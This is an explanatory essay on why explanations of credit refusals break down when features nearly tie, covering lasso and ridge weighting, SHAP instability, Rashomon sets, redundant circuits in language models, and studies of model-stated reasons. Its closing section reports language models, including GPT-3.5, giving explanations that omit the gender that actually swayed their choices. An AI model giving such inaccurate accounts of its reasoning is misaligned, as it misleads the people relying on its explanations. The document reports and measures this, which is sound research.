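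A simple model fixes only two of the three faults of explanations in a near-tie. The points on Applicant A's scorecard are the actual basis of the decision, and the lender computes them before deciding, so an explanation that reports them is neither insincere nor produced after the fact. But a short explanation still isn't unique, because the near-tie is in the decision itself, not in the tool that explains it. The scorecard is the kind of model that Babic and Cohen recommend, yet A's refusal has eight equally good one-feature explanations and B's has 28 two-feature ones.

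A simple 23-feature model that Rudin and colleagues built for FICO's credit data, and that Bertossi and colleagues later reconstructed, supports this. Rudin and colleagues designed the model to be readable, but it still came with a separate method for choosing which reasons to report, and that method could rank a decisive feature third.

### Using fewer features

A developer can simplify a model in several ways, but not all of them affect ties. Selbst and Barocas describe a common constraint in credit scoring, under which raising a feature's value must always move the score in the same direction. The constraint would have prevented Taylor's strange residence rule, but all eight features on A's scorecard already satisfy it. To make ties smaller, the developer has to use fewer features.

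Dropping features from a model reduces accuracy when the features record unrelated facts. Suppose eight unrelated features each have a correlation of 0.2 with repayment. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, can explain 4 percent of the variation in repayment with one of these features, 16 percent with four, and 32 percent with all eight.

The choice of which four to keep can also change who gets a loan. If the lender halves the cutoff to 25 and keeps features 1 to 4, Applicant A scores 24 and is one point short again. If it keeps features 5 to 8, A scores 25 and gets the loan. There are 70 ways to keep four of the eight features, and A succeeds under the 35 that include feature 8. The lender can list every feature it used within the customary four reasons, but its arbitrary choice of features now affects the decision as well as the notice.

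When two features record nearly the same fact, dropping one costs almost nothing. Developers often leave this to the training process by adding a penalty for complexity, so that training balances accuracy against simplicity. One widely used penalty, the lasso, adds up the sizes of the weights. Another, ridge regression, adds up their squares. For two features with weights w₁ and w₂, the penalties are

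lasso: λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

ridge: λ(w₁² + w₂²)

where λ sets how strongly training favours small weights.

If the two features are identical, the predictions depend only on the sum of the weights. Suppose the best sum is 6. The lasso penalty is 6λ whether the weights are 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, so neither the data nor the penalty determines the split. The ridge penalty is 36λ for 6 and 0 but 18λ for 3 and 3, so ridge regression always divides the weight equally.

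Real features are rarely identical, and when they are only similar, small accidents in the data determine how the lasso weights them. For example, a lender might record the share of bills each applicant paid on time over the past 12 months and over the past 13. In this example, the two shares have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and their correlations with repayment in the lender's data are 0.50 and 0.49. The table gives the weights when all quantities are on a common scale and training minimises half the average squared error plus the penalty. λ is 0.1 for the lasso and 0.25 for ridge regression, so that both methods give the pair almost the same total weight.

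| Training method | Weight on 12-month record | Weight on 13-month record |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Lasso | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ridge regression | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Without a penalty, the model counts a good 13-month record against people. Ridge regression gives the two records almost equal weight, and the lasso gives no weight to the 13-month record. If the two correlations with repayment were reversed in another sample of borrowers, the lasso would put all the weight on the 13-month record, while the ridge weights would change by only 0.02. The lasso drops the weaker feature here whenever its correlation with repayment is lower by 0.004 or more, and a gap of that size can easily arise by chance with a few hundred past loans.

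The effect depends on how much the features overlap. When two features are near-copies, the lasso can strongly favor one even though the data contain almost no evidence that it is more predictive. If they were equally predictive but unrelated, the lasso would give them equal weights, or drop both if they were too weak.

The lasso helps with short lists because it doesn't split the weight of payment history between two near-copies, so payment history can appear at the top where it belongs. Selbst and Barocas add that the lasso was originally meant to improve accuracy by ignoring weak patterns that may be peculiar to the training data. Simplifying a model does not always make its predictions worse.

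A defender can reply that the explanation is true of the model in use, even if a critic objects that the 12-month record looks uniquely important only because training removed its near-equal. Changing the 13-month record does not change the lender's score, so a notice that leaves it out omits no cause of the refusal. A short list for Applicant A, by contrast, leaves out features that did affect the score.

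The reply successfully defends the explanation, but it doesn't justify the model. Nobody would mind whether a lender counts 12 months or 13. But suppose that length of employment and length of residence were almost as closely related in a lender's data, and that the lasso happened to keep employment. Someone who had recently changed jobs but had lived in the same house for 20 years might be refused, and would have been approved if the lasso had happened to keep residence instead. "Length of employment" would be the true reason for the refusal, but the applicant couldn't tell from the whole rule that there had been an alternative. Only a record of how the lender built the model would show that, which is why Selbst and Barocas want developers to document the options they considered and rejected.

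## Whether one feature can be shown to matter most

If the lasso had kept length of residence instead of length of employment, a different feature would have come first in the applicant's notice. Researchers have recorded many such reversals. A ranking can be unstable for four different reasons, and only one of them is the problem that Selbst and Barocas describe, so not every reversal is evidence that near-ties are common.

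| Why the ranking is unstable | What stays the same | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation method relies on random samples | Model, applicant and method | Use more computing time |
| The lender changes the method or reference point | Model and applicant | Commit to one choice in advance |
| The lender retrains the model | Applicant, and often the data | Explain only the model that made the decision |
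| Several features contribute equally in one model | Everything | Nothing, short of changing the model |

Selbst and Barocas's claim is about the last row. Seven of applicant A's features have the same score, even though A's scorecard involves no sampling or retraining. The other three sources are indirect evidence at best. An unstable ranking can result from a near-tie, because nearly equal features change places easily, but it can also arise without one.

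### Rerunning the same explanation

Calculating an exact Shapley value (the measure of a feature's contribution that SHAP uses) for a model with 20 features requires evaluating more than a million combinations of features. Programs usually estimate the value from a random sample of these combinations instead, so two runs can rank the features differently.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether a top rank is more than an accident of sampling. They estimate how much each feature's score would vary from run to run, and accept the leader only if its margin over every other feature is too large to be a likely fluke. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the number of samples needed for each of the two features is roughly

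n = (z / gap)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where the gap is the difference between their scores, σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much single samples vary, and z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the work, and no number of samples can separate an exact tie.

They tried the test on neural networks trained on five public datasets, using 30 cases from each. One dataset, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. For more than a quarter of the 30 applicants, the test could not confirm the top feature at the 5% level. In the median case it confirmed only the top rank, though in one case it confirmed the order of the first six. Thirty people is a small sample, and a failed test doesn't prove a tie, since more computing might have separated the features.

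Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often the leading feature changes between runs of SHAP. SHAP fills in "missing" features with values from a sample of past cases. The researchers kept the model and the person fixed, drew a new sample of 100 past cases for each of five runs, and compared every pair of runs. With one type of neural network, the leading feature differed in 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit and 42.9% on a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit. On the larger dataset, the five runs did not all give the same leading feature for about two thirds of the 9,000 people.

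The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one of the five runs, but savings, checking account and credit history in another. Over the five runs, the median contributions of the four leading features lay between 0.038 and 0.055, while the estimate for savings alone ranged from 0.028 to 0.065, a wider spread than the differences between those medians. This case was unusual. The median applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

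More computation removes much of the disagreement between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the membership of the top three changed in 49% of comparisons with samples of 100 past cases and in 19% with samples of 1,600. On a small diabetes dataset, where the researchers could use every training case and every combination of features, the disagreement fell to about zero. Hwang and colleagues suggest that close contributions explain the reversals, which is plausible, but they did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features in individual explanations. Their results show that a lender shouldn't trust a single run that uses few samples, but not how many of the 9,000 people would still have nearly tied features in an exact calculation.

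### Changing the method or the comparison

A lender can get the same ranking every time by fixing the sample of past cases or replacing it with a summary. Hwang and colleagues tried a common method that reduces the training data to 100 representative points. The runs then agreed with each other much better. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with ordinary random samples. Using a summary changes the reference point, so the rankings consistently answer a slightly different question.

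Such differences can arise without a near-tie. The CFPB's two approved reference points gave Applicant A two lists with no feature in common, and under each reference point the fourth reason was far ahead of the fifth. According to Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that different methods, such as LIME and SHAP, also often disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners resolve these disagreements with improvised rules of thumb.

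Patel's own experiment, by contrast, found that rankings hardly changed. Patel trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, froze it, and rounded everyone's age to one of 3, 5 or 10 values before passing it to the model. Patel then compared explanations for 120 people before and after the rounding. The SHAP value for age typically changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between two runs on unchanged data. Yet the median person kept the same top three features in every version, and the median rank correlation between the old and new orders never fell below 0.979, where 1 means an identical order. Age's own rank was less stable, moving at least one place for 80% of people under the coarsest rounding.

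Patel's result shows that a large change in one feature's number need not change the top of the list. Defenders of short lists can fairly cite this, since applicants see the list and not the numbers. But Patel recoded only one feature in one model, and critics would have predicted the same result if the leading features' numbers were already far apart.

The most relevant test of commercial explanation tools comes from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) evaluated tools from seven companies, along with several open-source ones, on tasks that lenders have to perform. FinRegLab's summary, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), reports that some tools gave reliable information about key aspects of a model's behaviour, but none was best at every task, and the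 right choice depended on the model. Lenders, advocates and other experts whom FinRegLab consulted were still debating whether the information is good enough to rely on.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know which features influenced a refusal, but it is less useful for ranking them. A tool can correctly identify eight features that lowered a score without providing a good basis for putting any one of them first.

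### Retraining the model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have three attractive properties at once when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They define importance for a whole model, for example as the average size of a feature's SHAP value over many people. The three properties are:

- **Faithful**: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it greater importance.
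- **Stable**: the ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- **Complete**: the ranking orders every pair of features.

The proof is short. Suppose length of employment and length of residence are strongly correlated, and that training can produce one model that relies more on employment and another that relies more on residence. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say employment. If the ranking is stable, it puts employment higher for both models. But a faithful ranking must put residence higher for the model that relies more on residence, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts residence higher instead, the same contradiction arises for the model that relies more on employment.

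The argument requires only two models that rank the features differently, and collinearity tends to produce them. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them in a model that relies more on employment gives an equally accurate model that relies more on residence. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

The theorem does not apply if a lender gives up stability. A notice has to describe the model used to refuse the applicant, and no US rule requires other models to agree with it.

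The theorem also has little bearing on Applicant A. Suppose A's seven equal scores mean that those features are equally important. Any order of them is then faithful by the definition above, because faithfulness constrains only features that differ in importance. But Caraker and colleagues also prove a version with a stricter definition, under which a ranking may put one feature above another only if it is more important. Under that definition, nobody can completely rank A's features, even for a single model. This result is close to a mathematical form of Selbst and Barocas's objection, and it doesn't depend on retraining.

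To measure how common reversals are, the researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random numbers used in training. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, they checked whether the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. At least one pair met that test in 52 datasets, or 68%. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

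Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but their survey can't support that claim because they counted a dataset if any pair of features in the ranking was unstable. On German Credit, for instance, they flagged the applicant's type of job and whether the applicant had a telephone, which swapped places in 40% of comparisons. Neither was among the four most important features, so a lender who reports four reasons might never mention them. A dataset with more features also has more pairs that could flip, which probably explains part of the jump from 35% to 93%.

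Correlation alone doesn't cause reversals. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to a coin toss. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but very different importance, and swapped in only 2%. The researchers estimate the chance that a model reverses the usual order of two features as

Φ(−gap / spread)

where the gap is the average difference in importance, the spread is how much that difference varies from one model to the next, and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point. If the gap equals the spread, about 16% of models reverse the order. If it is twice the spread, about 2% do. On 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets the formula worked well except for the smallest gaps, where it predicted about twice as many reversals as occurred.

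Retraining can destabilize feature rankings far more than sampling noise does. On the breast cancer data, rerunning SHAP 20 times on one neural network gave unstable rankings for 11% of feature pairs, while training 20 networks did so for 87%. But Hwang and colleagues found that sampling noise generally mattered more than retraining on large datasets, and less on small ones.

Caraker and colleagues got opposite results in two lending examples. In a simulation, they trained 25 models on five correlated income features, including salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated features. The top reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants. In real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, they found no pairs of features with an unstable ranking, because the correlated features differed clearly in importance. The simulation's five income features were designed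 to measure much the same thing, and a notice that grouped them as "income" would have avoided many of the reversals in ranking.

### Why near-ties should be expected

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the classic example of models that are about equally accurate but use different features in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features from 30 for a formula, and typically many of the resulting formulas have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such formulas with almost no features in common, so each leads to a different conclusion about which features matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now use the term Rashomon set for all the models whose error is below some chosen limit.

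In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that adding up the features, with each put on a common scale and counted in the right direction, often predicts new cases about as well as a formula with carefully fitted weights, and sometimes better. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data, and when features are correlated, moving weight from one to another barely changes the total.

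Together these findings make it likely that a lender cannot tell from its data which feature best predicts repayment. They are less informative about a single refusal, because two features can have equal weight in the model while an applicant does very badly on one and well on the other. The feature on which the applicant did badly is then clearly the main reason for the refusal.

A simple calculation estimates how often near-ties would arise anyway. Suppose a lender weights all features equally, as Dawes's result would allow, and refuses everyone whose total is below a cutoff. Suppose also that each feature's scores follow a bell curve with the same average and spread. The lender ranks a refused applicant's features by how far each falls below average. The table shows roughly how often two features next to each other in this ranking are within a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of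 how widely applicants' scores vary) of each other.

| Lender's features | First and second reasons nearly tied | Fourth and fifth reasons nearly tied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 unrelated features | 14% | 26% |
| 8 features, each pair with a correlation of 0.9 | 38% | 62% |
| 500 unrelated features | 26% | 66% |

Even with equal weights, most applicants in the top row have a clear leading reason, because people rarely do equally badly at everything. Near-ties are more common between the fourth and fifth reasons, where a lender who gives four reasons has to cut the list. Near-ties at that cutoff become the norm when features are strongly correlated or numerous. Real features differ in weight and their scores don't follow bell curves, so the percentages for an actual lender could be much higher or lower. Unequal weights would generally make the leading reasons easier to separate.

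### Ranking only where the evidence agrees

If some features cannot be put in order, an explanation could admit it. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging each feature's importance over them, and reporting a tie when the average gap is too small to distinguish from chance. They calculate

Z = average gap / (spread / √M)

where M is the number of models, and treat a pair as unresolved if Z is below 1.96. "Tied" here means "not yet told apart", since a gap that 25 models can't detect may be clear with 200. In the simulated lending example, the averaged explanations gave every refused applicant a stable top reason, with income features tied in 12.3% of cases.

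Averaging can be less effective on real data. The two measures of cell size swapped ranks in 45% of comparisons between single models and in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average would have contained the same ones.

The larger problem for a lender is that an average over 25 models includes 24 that played no part in the refusal. In the earlier lasso example, the model in use ignored the 13-month payment record. Averaging over retrained models might rank the 12-month and 13-month records equally, and the notice would then give the applicant a reason that the lender's model never used. Averaging is useful for studying what predicts repayment, but not for telling an applicant why this lender refused them.

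Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose a stricter rule that involves no averaging. They rank one feature above another only if every good model agrees. In symbols, write φᵢ(h) for feature i's contribution in model h. Feature j ranks at least as high as feature i if

|φᵢ(h)| ≤ |φⱼ(h)| for every model h in the Rashomon set.

The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked. The method also drops any feature that raised the prediction in some good models and lowered it in others.

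An example with data from a formula in which features 1 and 2 play exactly the same role shows the advantage of a partial ordering. Five neural networks all learned to predict the outcome well. In a case where the two features had equal values, and so mattered equally, four of the networks ranked feature 2 above feature 1, and averaging all five gave feature 2 a lead of 4.65 to 3.90. The network that disagreed was the second most accurate. The partial ordering leaves features 1 and 2 unranked and puts both above feature 3, as all five networks did.

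Laberge and colleagues also applied the method to data on 1,446 house sales, considering every model of a certain type whose error was at most slightly above the lowest. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, two features shared the top position: the quality of its materials and its small first floor. In the best-fitting model, the lack of a garage also lowered the predicted price, but the direction of that effect varied among the good models, so the explanation omitted it. Raising the error limit admits more models and leaves fewer pairs of features that all the models rank in the same order, until the explanation is empty. Laberge and colleagues therefore look for a limit that they could raise slightly without losing the rankings they report.

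One suggestion is that people could read an unranked pair of features as "equally important" and use their own knowledge to choose between the two. That reading is risky because an unranked pair shows only that good models don't all rank the two features in the same order. Each model may still rely heavily on one feature and ignore the other.

A lender with only one model can also use a partial ordering, by keeping the comparisons that hold across reference points instead of across models. In Applicant A's case, feature 5 fell further short than features 6, 7 and 8 under both of the CFPB's methods. The two methods give different results for every comparison between features 1 to 4 and features 5 to 8. A partial ordering would therefore show that there is no single leading reason, which neither of the four-item lists would reveal. It would also still describe the scorecard used to refuse A,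 since it involves no other model.

### Measuring near-ties in real refusals

Most of the evidence on unstable rankings comes from researchers' own models, trained on public or simulated data. FinRegLab reports that machine-learning models decide credit applications from hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses every week, so there are many real refusals to examine.

A useful study would use a lender's working model and a random sample of the people it refused. The researchers would first combine features that record the same fact, so that two copies of payment history don't count as a tie. They would then calculate each feature's contribution precisely enough that rerunning the method doesn't change the order. For each refusal, they would record the gaps between the first and second reasons and between the fourth and fifth, and the share of the total shortfall that the first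 four cover. They would then repeat this with the other approved reference point and count how many of the four reasons remain in the top four.

Applicant A's two lists show that measuring the gaps alone is not enough. "Nearly equal" has no agreed definition, so the researchers should publish the whole range of gaps instead of a single percentage.

The closest existing evidence comes from Bertossi and colleagues, who found in FICO's data that changing one or two features is usually enough to reverse a high-risk prediction. Several different changes may each be enough, so a study of real refusals should also count how many equally small changes would have led to approval.

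Near-ties would be a minor problem for credit notices if the fourth reason usually ranked well ahead of the fifth and the same four reasons usually stayed on the list when the reference point changed. Selbst and Barocas's worry would apply to ordinary refusals if the lists often changed, or if four reasons usually accounted for only a small part of the shortfall. A lender already has the data to check this, and a regulator could ask several lenders for the same figures.

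## Redundant causes in neural networks and the reasons language models state

A study of real refusals would compare a model's input features with its decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the neural network so that they can describe the computation between the two. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides such an explanation into the algorithm the network follows and the algorithm's location in the network. If researchers could find both, perhaps nobody would have to choose among near-equal features.

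Applicant A's refusal is a tie even though the whole scorecard is visible, which suggests one limit to this hope. A tie is also much easier to overlook in a neural network than in a scorecard.

### Switching off one part at a time

The basic tool is ablation, which means switching off a part of a network to see what changes. A part may be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one word of a text to another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes several methods, including setting the part's activation (the numbers it produces) to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on a slightly different text. For example, a language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". A researcher can record a part's activation on "The managers", then run the model on "The manager" with the part fixed at that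 value. If "are" becomes much more likely, the part helps the model choose between singular and plural.

A circuit is a small set of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers think produces a behaviour. To find one, they typically test parts or connections one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output by more than some threshold. They then switch off everything outside the circuit and check that the network still behaves the same way.

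This procedure applies the but-for test to the parts of a network, and Mueller argues that it therefore misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons feed a third, whose output cannot exceed 10. Either neuron alone would bring the output to 9, and together they bring it to 10. Switching off one lowers the output by only 1, while switching off both lowers it by 10. A researcher who tests neurons one at a time and ignores effects smaller than 2 would conclude that neither matters.

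Mueller distinguishes overdetermination, where both causes act at once, from preemption, where one cause acts before the other can. In an example of preemption, the Old Boys' Club Bank refused Alice before it considered her bad credit.

Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, because a researcher who knows the first cause can switch it off and see what takes over. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find that first cause, but it can do so only if the backup doesn't fully make up for the loss. With a perfect backup, removing either cause alone changes nothing, so ablation misses both. With overdetermination, researchers have no clear place to start and may have to test whole sets of parts.

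Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts have the same effect, their contributions often add up, so each makes a measurable difference. But researchers can still leave these parts out of a circuit, because they include only parts whose effect passes a threshold. If 100 parts each contribute 1 percent of an effect and the threshold is 2 percent, the circuit is empty even though the parts together account for the whole effect. A threshold like this would also exclude a long list of nearly tied features from an explanation of a credit model's decision.

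Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Researchers who accept missing a few parts to keep the search manageable would then systematically overlook whatever the network stores in several places, rather than missing parts at random.

### Two nodes and three circuits

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false findings, even in networks with random weights. It attributes the underlying problem to redundant causes and works through a minimal example.

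A network takes an input of 0 or 1. Two internal nodes each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. Switching off both leaves the output at 0, which is wrong whenever the input is 1.

Three circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly: the left node alone, the right node alone, and the pair. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the explanation worse, because it rules out only the pair, which is the accurate description. The two nodes have exactly the same role, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

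Forcing a node on does distinguish the circuits. The table shows the output of the whole network and of each candidate circuit with the nodes outside it kept off.

| | No intervention | Input 0, left node forced to 1 | Input 0, right node forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | same as input | 1 | 1 |
| Left node only | same as input | 1 | 0 |
| Right node only | same as input | 0 | 1 |
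| Both nodes | same as input | 1 | 1 |
| Neither node | always 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the whole network in every column. With the extra tests, we can correctly report that the two nodes are equally important instead of arbitrarily choosing the left or right one.

In this example, the researchers knew which interventions would distinguish the circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls finding such interventions in larger networks an open problem. It also reports that Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Many remained after the team kept only small circuits that reproduced the behaviour well.

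### Removing a part and restoring it

When the input is 1, each node alone is a sufficient reason for the output, and the pair is a decision-changing set, to use the terms from the discussion of refusals. A circuit therefore needs only one of the nodes to reproduce the behaviour, but it must contain both for its removal to destroy the behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that, in general, the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour includes just one of any set of alternatives, while the smallest one whose removal destroys it includes all of them.

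Chen and colleagues propose combining two tests to find alternatives, meaning parts of a network that are each enough to produce a behaviour. A removal test starts from a normal run and gives one part the value it would have on a different text. A restoration test starts from a run on the different text and gives one part its value from the normal run. If either of two parts is enough, removing one has no effect but restoring one brings the behaviour back, so only the restoration test finds them. If the behaviour needs both parts, only the removal test finds them. Parts whose contributions add up appear in both tests. Most searches for circuits use removal alone, so they recover sets of alternatives only in part or not at all. In language models, Chen and colleagues found that alternatives typically link backup paths for the same function.

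Even this combination fails to explain applicant B's refusal. Raising one of B's scores to 10 doesn't reverse the refusal. If the researcher instead starts with an approved file of eight tens and replaces one 10 with B's 5, the total is 75, which still passes. Neither test detects any of B's eight features, because the decision depends on how many scores are low. The tests do work if the researcher measures the total instead of the decision, since each replacement changes it by 5 points. The choice of measurement can therefore matter as much as the choice of which parts to switch off.

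### Language models that compensate

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Kevin Wang and colleagues described it in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, help the model write "Mary". When the researchers switched these off, other heads compensated for much of the loss. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model and named it the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied compensation more broadly in 2024 and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

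In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the compensation hides, using the margin by which GPT-2 small favours the correct name over the other one. Switching off the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 percent, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Switching off all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups were compensating, the researchers switched off the name movers and held the backups at their usual outputs. The margin then fell by a further 0.57.

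Gong and colleagues also developed a way to search for backup heads. They measure how much removing each head changes the output, first with the name movers working and then with them off, and rank heads by the increase. This ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model and 50% for guessing. The researchers also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part until something else fails.

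Using the method requires knowing which parts to remove first, so it suits preemption better than overdetermination. The evidence for it is also weaker outside this one circuit. The ranking agreed with measured compensation in eleven of twelve tests on GPT-2 small, which covered four types of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit always worked better than adding random ones, but it beat a simpler way of choosing heads on only five.

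Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why single-part scores go wrong. They show that the two tests are related by

effect of removal = effect of restoration + interaction

where the interaction measures how much the part's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the two-node example, removing the left node has an effect of 0 and restoring it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. The redundancy cancels the node's whole effect. If the output needed both nodes, removal would have an effect of 1, restoration 0, and the interaction would be +1. The backup heads in GPT-2 small have negative interactions, which is why removal tests rate them as unimportant.

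Ranking heads by restoration doesn't solve the problem, because heads that work only in combination with others then score close to zero. The two rankings are almost the same when the normal text and the comparison text differ by a single word, with a correlation of 0.996 on one grammar task. With a less similar comparison text, the correlation on a name-completion task fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. As with a lender's choice of average, the comparison text researchers choose can determine which head they name as most important. Scores for single parts also fail to predict the effect of switching off a group. In GPT-2 small, switching off all 144 heads did less damage than switching off only the 26 in the circuit.

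### Backups or counterweights

A rival account denies that anything switches on when a part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were active all along. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Instead of switching a neuron off, they adjusted the strength of its signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each later part contributed to the correct answer, and found that the contribution was close to a straight line:

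contribution = baseline + slope × λ

Suppose a part has a baseline of 2 and a slope of −1. It contributes 1 in the normal model and 2 when the earlier signal is removed. The part follows the same rule in both cases, though the increase could be mistaken for a backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative slope a counterweight. Some counterweights oppose the correct answer in the normal model, so removing the earlier signal mainly reduces that opposition.

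Of the 81 later parts the researchers tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. A backup that switches on should not respond until the signal falls below some level. To test for this, the researchers fitted each line to three signal strengths and used it to predict the response at two strengths in between. The typical error was 9% of the part's range. This is good evidence for a gradual response, though so few points can't rule out every other smooth curve. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-completing heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

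The figures from Gong and colleagues are compatible with this account. The backup heads they studied already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and contributed more as the researchers switched off more name movers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes together in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier information, the backup response grew and the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero.

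If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of what looks like preemption is a set of opposing contributions that are always present. That would make it easier to study, because researchers could measure it without first removing parts of the network. But the effect of removing a part would still be a poor guide to what that part was doing. If a neuron adds 10 to the output and also causes another part to subtract 6, removing the neuron lowers the output by only 4.

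Language models do not always have such ties or backups. In each of the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, reversing the signal in one or two neurons removed more than half of the model's preference for the correct answer. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in four models for distinguishing living from non-living things. When the researchers removed each circuit and ran the same search on the rest of the network, they found almost nothing that could replace it. They caution that the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many parts.

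### The reply that every science has this problem

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that redundant causes are no special obstacle to explaining neural networks, because every science that intervenes in complex systems faces them, including research that stimulates the human brain. Language model researchers are unusually well placed to deal with them because they can run the same model on the same input as often as they like and switch off something different each time. Yetman compares this to using a time machine to return to a house fire and prevent one of its two causes.

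Yetman adds that discovering that a behaviour is overdetermined is a way of explaining it. For example, a beaver may build a dam both because it instinctively responds to running water and because it tends to copy other beavers. Someone who learns this understands better why the beaver built the dam, and doesn't need to decide which cause was the real one.

Mueller largely agrees with Yetman and concludes that interventions remain the best available tool. They differ mainly on how hard the problem is in practice. Repeating the experiment helps only if researchers remove the right parts together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and more than nine quadrillion groups of eleven. The name movers and their backups form a group of that size, which researchers found by guessing which heads did similar work. A single ablation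 that has no effect is therefore very weak evidence that a part does not matter, though Yetman is right that nothing prevents an explanation in principle.

Redundancy inside a model may not matter to someone who wants to know why a lender refused them. Suppose a credit network stores the applicant's income in two neurons, either of which would be enough to cause a refusal. Researchers could not say which neuron was responsible, but "income" would still be the right answer for the applicant. Even a perfect description of a circuit that adds up eight features, however, would not break Applicant A's tie. Mechanistic research can establish which features a model actually combines and how, but choosing which of them to mention is a separate problem.

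### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can also explain their decisions in words, which requires no access to their internals. A lender could ask a model why it recommended refusing a loan and receive a fluent paragraph naming two or three features. This explanation is also an output of the model, so researchers need an independent way to find out which features affected the decision.

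In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

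To measure this more generally, they used a second language model to list the features in each question and rewrite the question with one feature changed or deleted. They gave the original model each version 50 times. A feature's measured effect is how much the answers shift when it changes, and its stated importance is how often the explanations give it as a reason. A model's score is the correlation between the two, where 1 means the explanations mention features in proportion to their effects and 0 means there is no relation. The researchers tested 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

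| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

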